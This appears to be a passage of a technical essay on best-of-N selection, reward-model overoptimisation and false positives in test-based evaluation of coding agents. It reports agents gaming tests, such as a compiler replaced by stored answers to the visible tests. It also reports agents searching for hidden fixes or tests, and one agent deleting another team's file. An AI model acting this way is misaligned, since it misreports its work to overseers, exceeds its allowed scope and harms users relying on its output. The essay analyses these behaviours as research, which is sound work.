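Neither formula contains the scores themselves. Doubling every score, or squaring them all if they are positive, doesn't change their ranks, so the system serves the same program, although doubling only the readability points can change the order. The size of a lead has no effect either. C beat D by 0.3 points, and the system would still have served C if the lead had been 0.001.

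Sriraman and Block (2026) object to measuring an evaluator by the squared difference between its scores and the true scores, as earlier theory often did, because rescaling the scores changes that difference but not which response best-of-N picks. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, they instead use the share of response pairs that the evaluator puts in the wrong order.

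### The top of the ranking decides

Even that share can mislead, because it averages over all pairs while selection depends mainly on the top 1/N of scores. Suppose that 1% of the generator's programs contain nothing but stored answers to the visible tests. Suppose also that the evaluator puts all of these at the top and orders every other pair correctly. It then gets about 98% of random pairs right, which would be an excellent result for a reward model. At N = 64, the chance that the pool contains at least one of the worthless programs is

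1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47

and whenever the pool contains one, the system serves one. The user gets a worthless program almost half the time.

Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N can raise the rate of pairwise errors by a factor of at most N, because it makes no output more than N times as likely. In the example, the error rate is 2% when comparing two ordinary candidates and about 47% when comparing a winner with an ordinary candidate, an increase by a factor of roughly 24.

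A small trial may not reveal such a fault. If it affects only the top 0.1% of scores, it determines the served program in 1% of requests at N = 10, 6% at N = 64 and 63% at N = 1,000. According to a bound from Gui and colleagues, if two evaluators' Q differs only in the top share δ of ranks, their V(N) differs by at most N × δ times the range of true quality.

It is less clear how often real evaluators are accurate on average but wrong at the top. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 responses to each prompt, and tried to predict where a smaller N would give more correct answers. They scored each predictor from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of the cases. A measure that used only the top eighth of the ranking scored 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. For these reward models, then,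 poor ranking at the top mostly went along with poor ranking elsewhere. A pool of 32 responses is too small to reliably show a fault in the top 1%.

### What selection cannot reach

Best-of-N multiplies each program's probability by a factor, and a program that the generator never writes still has a probability of zero after selection, so no evaluator can beat oracle pass@N.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows this limit and how easily a system falls short of it. A small model answered each of 512 school mathematics questions 32 times, and an evaluator marked every answer right or wrong. The experimenters then made the evaluator less accurate by flipping some of its verdicts at random.

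| How the system chose among 32 answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 20.9% |
| Perfect evaluator | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Evaluator that checked only the format | 21.3% |

The perfect evaluator matched oracle pass@32 exactly. An evaluator that was right 90% of the time scored 24 points lower. The loss is this large because some hard questions have only one correct answer among the 32. On such a question, the evaluator mistakenly passes about three of the 31 wrong answers, so the correct answer, if it passes, is one of about four to choose from. Selecting by the format check did no better than selecting by coin flip, although the check measured a real property of the answers.

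Programs that the generator rarely writes are nearly as hard to reach. If a program appears once in a million attempts, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million. Sriraman and Block show that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample and score needs roughly M samples to match a distribution that makes good outputs M times as likely.

The KL formula shows the same limit. It grows with the logarithm of N, so doubling the pool adds less than 0.7 nats. Choosing from three candidates gives a divergence of at most 0.43 nats and choosing from twenty at most 2.05, while reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates for every request. OpenAI says reinforcement learning could take its summarisation models to roughly 10 nats before true quality began to fall. By that standard best-of-N is a weak optimiser, but a few nats can still do a lot of damage. A system that served only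 the 1% of programs with stored answers would have a divergence of just log 100, or 4.61 nats, and best-of-64 serves them almost half the time with a divergence of 3.17 nats.

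## When more candidates make the served answer worse

Choosing the top-scoring candidate from a larger pool can cause two problems, which people often treat as one. The winner's curse means that the winning score overstates how good the winner is, by more as the pool grows, even if the served answers are still improving. In overoptimisation, the served answers get worse as the pool grows. The average winning score rises in both cases, so a developer who watches only the scores can't tell them apart.

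### The winner's curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who guessed too high, so the winner overpays. Khalaf and colleagues apply the term to best-of-N, but they also use it for the later collapse of true quality, which overestimation alone doesn't explain.

Suppose that a score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Gao and colleagues give the true quality to expect behind a given score:

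expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is 1/2, so only half of any lead in the score is real. With an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both quality and error, the winners look like this:

| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
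|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The score overstates quality by 0.73 points at N = 4 and by 2.29 at N = 1,000. On these assumptions, though, every increase in N still gives the user a better answer.

The developer could remove this curse by halving every score, but best-of-N would still pick the same candidates, because it uses only the order of the scores. Rescaling therefore can't fix overoptimisation, which happens when the order is wrong near the top.

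### Four ways a proxy fails

In 2017 the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant divided the failures that Goodhart's law describes into four kinds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines each kind by what breaks the statistical link between the proxy and the goal.

The first kind is regressional. Any imperfect proxy contains some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raises the score. The winner's curse is an example.

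In an extremal failure, selection picks candidates so extreme that the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Overoptimisation in best-of-N is usually extremal, because the score tracks quality among ordinary candidates but not among the very highest scorers.

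A causal failure occurs when the person relying on a proxy changes it directly and so breaks its link to quality. Suppose that careful programmers document their code, so documented programs are more often correct. Picking documented programs from an existing pool then tends to pick careful work. Adding "document your code" to the prompt gives every program documentation without making any of them more carefully written, so documentation no longer helps identify the correct ones.

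The fourth kind, adversarial failure, requires an agent with goals of its own, such as a generator that writes programs to get high scores from the evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to cause this kind of failure and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

The kinds overlap a little. Random error is regressional by definition. It never lowers quality when the errors are normally distributed, but it does under some other distributions.

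### One broken program in a hundred

Suppose again that 1% of the generator's programs are broken but outscore all the others. The point at which extra candidates stop helping also depends on how good the other 99% are. Suppose that among these, the chance of being correct rises evenly with rank, from 0% for the lowest-ranked program to 100% for the highest.

The system can serve a correct program only if the pool contains no broken one, which has probability 0.99^N. The winner is then the best of N ordinary programs. Its average rank among ordinary programs is N/(N + 1), which here is also its chance of being correct. So the expected true quality is

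V(N) = 0.99^N × N/(N + 1)

| N | No broken program in the pool | Winner correct in that case | V(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The first few candidates bring most of the benefit. Quality is highest at N = 9 and N = 10, which tie, and from N = 69 onward the system does worse than a single attempt. At N = 256, it uses 256 times as much computation as a single attempt and is wrong 92% of the time.

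The position of the peak follows from a short calculation. If a share e of programs is broken, one more candidate helps as long as

e × (N + 1)² < 1

so the peak lies close to 1/√e. Moving it from about 10 candidates to about 100 means reducing the broken share from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment

By 2022 researchers had often seen overoptimisation but seldom measured it. Gao and colleagues measured it by using their "gold" reward model in place of human readers. This model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team set aside a tenth of the labels for checking and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement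 learning, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell with both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R for the gain in gold score, they fitted these curves:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α mostly sets how fast quality climbs at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1), where their slopes are zero. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial, and they note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

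The team chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The curve predicted the new results well.

This curve is a parabola in d, so the whole gain is lost at twice the peak's value of d. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so the decline takes many candidates. A parabola that peaks at N = 10 would return to its starting level at about N = 740. The example with 1% broken programs also peaks at 10 but returns to its starting level by 69, so a single sharp fault at the top can erase the gain with far fewer candidates than the fitted curves suggest.

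With larger proxy models, β was smaller, so the quality of the selected answers declined more gently. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, and its answer quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller generator's.

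Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using Garrabrant's kinds of error. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d. They attribute the gap between that line's slope and the smaller α to regressional error, and they attribute β mainly to extremal error. This is an interpretation, because the experiment doesn't separate the causes.

The curves also describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. One was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a small proxy of 12 million parameters:

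| N | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Selecting from ten candidates gave the riddle's right answer, a sponge, but selecting from a hundred gave a pothole. The gold model, used as the measure of true quality, also rated the pothole above the sponge, so it was wrong about this riddle too. Gao and colleagues list this kind of gap between the gold score and what people want as the main limitation of their experiment.

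*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar design with newer models to study the effect of training data. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the experiments tried up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached grew very slowly, roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Squaring the amount of data, say from 500 comparisons to 250,000, raises √(log M) by only 41%.

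The slow growth is better established than its exact form. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better when the labels contained random mistakes. Aouad and colleagues also derive the square root from an idealised model in which true quality is normally distributed. In that model, the KL divergence worth allowing grows with log M, so the useful number of candidates grows at a rate between √M and M.

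### When there is a single peak

Khalaf and colleagues formally define overoptimisation for methods that select among samples, calling it inference-time reward hacking. The definition applies to any method with a setting, such as N, that raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, true quality is always lower than at that value while the proxy score and divergence keep rising. They define the hacking threshold as the largest such value. This doesn't work if taken literally, because once quality is falling steadily, every value gives higher quality than all later ones. In practice they use the value where true quality peaks, which is N = 10 in the example above.

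They also state that, as N increases, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It would then rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which pattern occurs depends on Q, the average true quality at each rank. If Q rises at the lowest ranks and falls at the highest, true quality rises and then falls.

The theorem requires the selection method to meet two technical conditions, and best-of-N meets both. Roughly, a higher setting must always shift probability towards higher ranks, and the proportional effect of raising the setting must increase steadily with rank. The only conditions on true quality are that it is bounded and never negative.

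That last condition is too weak. In the earlier example, suppose the highest-scoring program in every 10,000 is correct rather than broken. V(N) then peaks at 0.82, drops to 0.055 at N = 500 and recovers to 0.63 at N = 10,000. It changes direction twice even though quality always stays between 0 and 1.

Gui and colleagues prove a version that avoids this problem, in which V(N) has no more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, then V(N) has at most one, and the first N at which another candidate brings no gain is the best N overall. A developer therefore needs to know something about Q's shape before treating the first peak as the only one.

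### How the largest errors decide the outcome

Whether quality falls at all depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. An extremely high score may mean that the program is good or that the evaluator badly overrated it. Overrating is more plausible if huge errors are only a little rarer than large ones.

Suppose half of all programs are correct and worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and a program's score is its worth plus an error. A correct program scores 10 if its error is 9, and an incorrect program scores 10 if its error is 10. Since the two kinds of program are equally common, the odds that a program scoring 10 is correct are the probability density of an error of 9 divided by that of an error of 10.

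Whether more candidates make the served answer worse depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning its rare large values. With Gaussian (normal) errors, the probability falls by a larger factor with each further unit of error. With Laplace errors, the factor is constant. With heavy-tailed errors, it shrinks towards 1, so an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

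The table gives the probability that a program with a given score is correct. The first three columns use errors with a scale of 1, and the heavy-tailed column among them uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The last column uses Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 for correct programs and 2 for incorrect ones.

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed | Gaussian, larger for incorrect programs |
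|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

Larger pools produce higher winning scores, so each column also shows how best-of-N behaves as N grows. Gui and colleagues prove the general result for any bounded true quality, provided the errors are independent of it. With Gaussian errors, the served output's quality approaches the best possible as N grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere between the average and the best. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, as if the system had picked a candidate at random. In the heavy-tailed example above, they calculate that the best N is 11.

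Returning to the average wastes the extra computation but leaves the user no worse off than with a single attempt. The last column is worse because the evaluator's errors there depend on the program's quality. Incorrect programs have more widely spread scores, so they receive nearly all the highest scores, and the system serves an incorrect program almost every time. The same is true of the 1% example, where only broken programs receive the huge overestimates.

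This could easily happen with software, where correct solutions may resemble one another while incorrect ones range from programs that crash to polished programs with a subtle mistake. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with errors that grew as quality fell, the evaluator ordered about 83% of pairs correctly, but average quality still peaked at 32 candidates and then declined.

Kwa and colleagues had already proved related results for true quality with no upper limit. They modelled selection as accepting any output whose score exceeds a threshold, and raised the threshold indefinitely. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of accepted outputs falls back to the average, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error's tail is instead lighter than that of any exponential distribution, expected quality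 grows without limit.

These theorems describe what happens as selection increases indefinitely, a limit that a real system may never approach. When Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed but looks almost Gaussian, quality was still rising at N = 512. They also prove that a curve measured up to some N cannot rule out a fall at larger N.

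### What happened with real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two publicly available reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model, and also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. This is only indirect evidence about the reward models' errors, and the researchers doubt that those errors are independent of quality in practice.

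One of their two models, Starling-7B-alpha, did badly on code when Gui and colleagues tested it. Their test covered 65 pairings, with 13 reward models each judging five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short Python programs. The answers came from a public 2024 collection, generated by four models from the same year. These included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than current models.

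For each pairing, Gui and colleagues compared the top-scoring eighth of answers with the average answer. The top answers were at least as likely to be correct in 59 pairings and less likely in the other six, all of which involved MBPP+, a benchmark of Python exercises.

| Reward model | Correct program scored above incorrect one | Best N | Correctness lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 0.059 |
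| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 0.076 |

Correctness clearly rose and then fell only with Eurus-RM-7B. It peaked at N = 2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, selection reduced correctness from the start, so a single attempt was best. The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B lack firm statistical support.

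In this test, poor ranking at the top mostly went along with poor ranking elsewhere. The second column shows that four of the six models put correct and incorrect programs in the right order less than half the time, and the other two were barely better than chance.

The harm also depended on which model wrote the programs. Programs that Eurus-RM-7B ranked in the top eighth were 13 percentage points more likely to be correct than the generator's average program when the generator was Llama 3 8B, but about 13 points less likely when it was Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also helped with some generators and did harm with others. An N that is safe for one generator may therefore be harmful for another, even with the same evaluator and task.

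The incorrect programs near the top were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, more often free of syntax errors, and more likely to document the required function and include an explanation outside the code. Gui and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive because they didn't test whether any of them caused the high scores.

A separate experiment on mathematics used 256 answers per problem and four reward models, three of them from 2025. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of them produced a statistically supported fall in accuracy as the number of candidates grew. When they saw only the answer, presented as if the user had written it, accuracy fell with one model, Tulu 3 8B. It peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The fall was no longer statistically supported when the experimenters restored the usual conversation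 format with the question blanked out, so the odd format may have caused much of the fall.

Most pairings of reward model and task showed no harm from selection within the range tested, though the tests on code stopped at 32 candidates.

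## Programs that pass the tests without doing the job

Tests seem to avoid the errors of reward models. A reward model may overrate a wrong program because of its comments or tidy layout, whereas a test runs the program and compares its output with the right answer. Repeating the test requires no human judgment and normally gives the same result.

Someone has to use judgement in choosing the tests, before the evaluator runs them. The date parser in the earlier example takes eight digits, in groups of two, two and four, so there are 100 million possible inputs, and its evaluator tried eight. A program that gets eight varied dates right will usually get most others right too, but this becomes less reliable once a system picks programs because they passed, as Goodhart's law predicts.

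Tests can reject a correct program or pass a wrong one. The second error, a false positive, limits what repeated sampling can achieve.

### The false-positive ceiling

Suppose a system samples up to N candidates and stops at the first one that passes every test. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, and f the chance that a wrong candidate passes. Assume for now that correct candidates always pass.

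If p is 0.01 and f is 0.05, then 100 out of 10,000 candidates are correct, and all 100 pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, one in twenty passes, which makes 495. Only 100 of the 595 passing programs are correct, or 17%. In general,

correct share of passing candidates = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

N does not appear in this formula. Each candidate is a fresh draw, so a program that passes on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. N only affects how likely it is that something passes at all:

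chance that some candidate passes = 1 − (1 − p − (1 − p) × f)^N

| N | Nothing passes | Serves a correct program | Serves a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| 50 | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 17% | 83% |

Going from one attempt to fifty raises the chance of returning a wrong program from 5% to 79%. The chance of returning a correct one also rises, so this isn't overoptimisation. Both increases come from cases in which the system would otherwise have returned nothing.

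The system returns about five wrong programs for every correct one, so sampling is worthwhile only if a wrong program does less than a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. A developer who checks every result anyway might accept that ratio, but a company that puts the program straight into its payroll system probably wouldn't.

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f, which is 20 in this example. If half of all candidates are correct, 95% of those that pass are correct. If only one in a hundred candidates is correct, reaching even 90% would take tests that let through about one in 900 wrong programs.

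### Where the argument comes from

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan drew at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task from a range of models. They used the benchmark's original tests to decide which programs passed, and a much larger extended test set to measure whether programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs failed the extended tests. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's pass@1, so no number of attempts could have brought them level with a single attempt by GPT-4o.

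Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. They may be right, but the formula predicts much of the pattern without that explanation. A weaker model has a lower p, which reduces the correct share even if its wrong programs are no more likely than a stronger model's to pass the tests.

They also found that false positives made up a growing share of the served programs as the number of attempts rose. This seems to contradict the formula, but it happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a p of 0.5 and half a p of 0.01, with f at 0.05 for both. With one attempt, most of the programs that pass are for easy tasks, and 13% of the served programs are wrong. With fifty attempts, nearly all the hard tasks also have a passing program, usually a wrong one, and 43% of the served programs are wrong. The correct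 share stays constant within each group of equally hard tasks, but more of the served programs are for hard tasks.

When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even when they did not count the computation used. When they assumed greater harm, the best number could be zero. When they assumed little harm, the models differed more. False positives increased quickly with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, which still benefited from many more attempts. The researchers could not explain the difference.

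They also read ten false positives closely. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. These are ordinary mistakes. False positives also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs. A readability tie-breaker might therefore help a little on average, even though it picked the wrong date parser.

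### SpecBench

HumanEval's tasks each take a few lines of code. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 complete systems, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines).

For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests, 59 on average. Each visible test exercises one feature. The held-out tests, 93 on average, combine the features as a user would. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check that a query can join two tables and that it can group results. A held-out test joins two tables, groups the rows by a column from one of them and then filters the groups. Zhao and colleagues designed the held-out tests to demand nothing beyond the specification, and every task has a reference program that passes both sets. Their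 measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, all of which now have successors. Each agent ran in an outer loop that produced successive versions of the program. Under the "Linear" strategy, the agent keeps improving one program, and the loop returns the last version. "Autoresearch" does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score so far. "AIDE" builds a tree of versions and usually develops the highest-scoring one further. Autoresearch and AIDE both select versions by visible score. Unlike in best-of-N, the versions are not independent draws, because each builds on earlier ones and the agent sees the test results.

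Over about 2,000 runs, visible scores were close to 100% for almost every combination of agent and strategy, while held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, which the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none had a gap of zero.

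Keeping the best-scoring version had no consistent effect. Codex had its largest gap under Autoresearch and its best held-out score under AIDE. With OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap and the other two strategies did better. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three strategies. This fits the earlier analysis, in which whether selecting by score helps or harms depends on whether the top-scoring versions are really better.

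Longer searches did not close the gap either, and the worst gaps often widened. An earlier experiment by the same team, included as an appendix, shows a clearer trend. Three models spent 100 steps speeding up GPU kernels, small routines that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the routine alone, and the held-out measure was how fast a whole AI model trained with the routine built in. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a held-out gain by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100.

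In the most striking run, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Under AIDE, Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version could not compile anything. It was a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs, and Codex had obtained those outputs from a compiler already on the machine. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE chose it for its higher visible score.

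### Three causes of a gap

An incomplete program does real work but fails in situations that the visible tests don't cover. The date parser without the century rule is one example. A much larger one is Claude's C Compiler, 186,000 lines of code that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It translates valid programs well, but it also accepts many invalid ones that it should reject. Its makers developed it against a well-known set of more than 900 test programs, all of them valid.

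Agents can also structure code around what the tests check rather than what the specification asks for. In SpecBench's database task, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each kind of query. Each piece passed its own visible tests, but the pieces shared no information about tables and columns, so a query that needed several of them failed. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

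Deliberate cheating differs in that the agent passes the tests by a route the task rules out. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal through an unintended shortcut. The definition does not require an intent to deceive. The stored-answer compiler belongs here, though it is also the most extreme form of fitting code to tests. The border between the two causes is not sharp, and a program with one special case for a test it kept failing could fall on either side.

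SpecBench includes results for three compilers on the same task:

| Compiler | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, early version | 53% | 43% |
| Codex, stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% |

A selection rule that uses only the visible scores would rank Claude's C Compiler less than one point above a program that cannot compile anything. If the rule accepted every program scoring above 95%, it would treat the two as equal. The scores don't show why a program passed, so the rule can't distinguish between incomplete programs, programs fitted to the tests, and programs that cheat.

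Distinguishing programs that do the job from those that only pass the tests requires looking at the code or the record of how the agent wrote it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on short programming problems. The agent could open and change every file, including the test script, which made cheating easy. The researchers withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. They also had an AI judge look for cheating and used a program to detect changes to the test files. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases when checked against human review, and the held-out tests added little. However, an AI judge can be misled, for example by an agent's report on its own work.

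### Does SpecBench count incompetence as hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but most of it is arguably just incompetence, and some of their own results support this. When they classified the generated programs, deliberate exploits were rare, and isolated features and missed edge cases were far more common. Claude's C Compiler has a gap of 14.5 points although nobody tuned it to SpecBench's visible tests. They treat it as a case of over-optimisation against the other test set, which has only valid programs, though most engineers would probably call the compiler unfinished.

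The two sets of tests also differ in difficulty. Suppose each feature of a program passes its visible test but works in only 90% of real uses. If faults in different features are independent, a test that combines three features passes 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, so the program has a gap of 27 points without any gaming. A program that does nothing fails both sets and has a gap of zero, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a program is good.

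An experiment by Zhao and colleagues counts against the objection. They added tests of combined features to the visible set without changing the held-out tests. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agents could already make the features work together, but they did it much more often once the visible score depended on it. However, the same change widened the gap by 25 points in the compiler task and made almost no difference in several others, which suggests that the agents found those combinations too hard.

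So the gap comes partly from reward hacking and partly from inability, in proportions that vary by task. The stored-answer compiler is purely reward hacking, while the database is only partly so, because a user can still run simple queries on it.

The objection hardly affects the false-positive ceiling, because f includes every wrong program that passes, whatever the cause. It does affect what to expect from better models, because incomplete programs should become rarer as models improve, but AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

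### How often agents cheat

Cheating seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Yuntao Gui (2026) gave current models problems from real software projects and removed every copy of the answer from the environment. Nearly every model still looked for it. The agents searched the project's history for the official fix, and some also searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this behavior to training environments where the answer could be found.

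An agent that finds the official repair has a correct patch, which also passes held-out tests. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination", meaning that the agent used information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. This kind of cheating inflates p but does not change f. It makes the model look better on a benchmark than it is, and it doesn't help in real work, where nobody has written the repair yet.

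The broadest current figures are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are imprecise, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Some scenarios don't involve passing tests. In one, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using.

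To see what such rates would do to f, suppose a share h of attempts cheat and that every cheat passes the tests but is wrong. The remaining attempts behave as before, with the same p and f. Then

correct share of passing candidates = (1 − h) × p / (h + (1 − h) × (p + (1 − p) × f))

The table applies this to a hard task, where 1% of genuine attempts are correct, and an easier one, where half are. In both, 5% of incorrect genuine attempts pass the tests.

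| Share of attempts that cheat | Overall f, hard task | Correct share of passing programs, hard task | Correct share, easier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 16.8% | 95.2% |
| 0.8% | 5.8% | 14.8% | 93.8% |
| 8.0% | 12.7% | 6.8% | 81.7% |
| 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.6% | 22.6% |

Cheating could be much more common on hard tasks than the average rate of 0.8%, which looks almost harmless here. Gui's finding makes a mild concentration of this kind plausible. In the extreme case, where all the cheating occurred on the hardest tenth of tasks, the rate on those tasks would be 8%, and the third row would apply to them.

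Low rates of cheating also do more damage when the evaluator counts passed tests and genuine attempts rarely pass them all, as with the C compiler, because a cheating program then outscores everything else in the pool. If 0.8% of programs cheat, a pool of 50 contains at least one of them a third of the time. Under the earlier rule of thumb, quality peaks when N is near 1/√e, where e is the share of programs that are broken but have the top scores. This gives a best N of about 11.

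These calculations use rates from Gray Swan's scenarios, and rates from one set of tasks transfer badly to another. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on tasks with natural shortcuts and found exploit rates as low as 0%. In cybersecurity tests published in July 2026, AISI found that all five models attempted to cheat. The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a far higher rate from the evaluation group METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat about 80% of the time on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

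Reported cheating rates vary partly because researchers detect cheating in different ways. AISI used a language model to review the records and treats its rates as minimum estimates. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them, so it doesn't need a judge. This method reliably counts the use of planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others.

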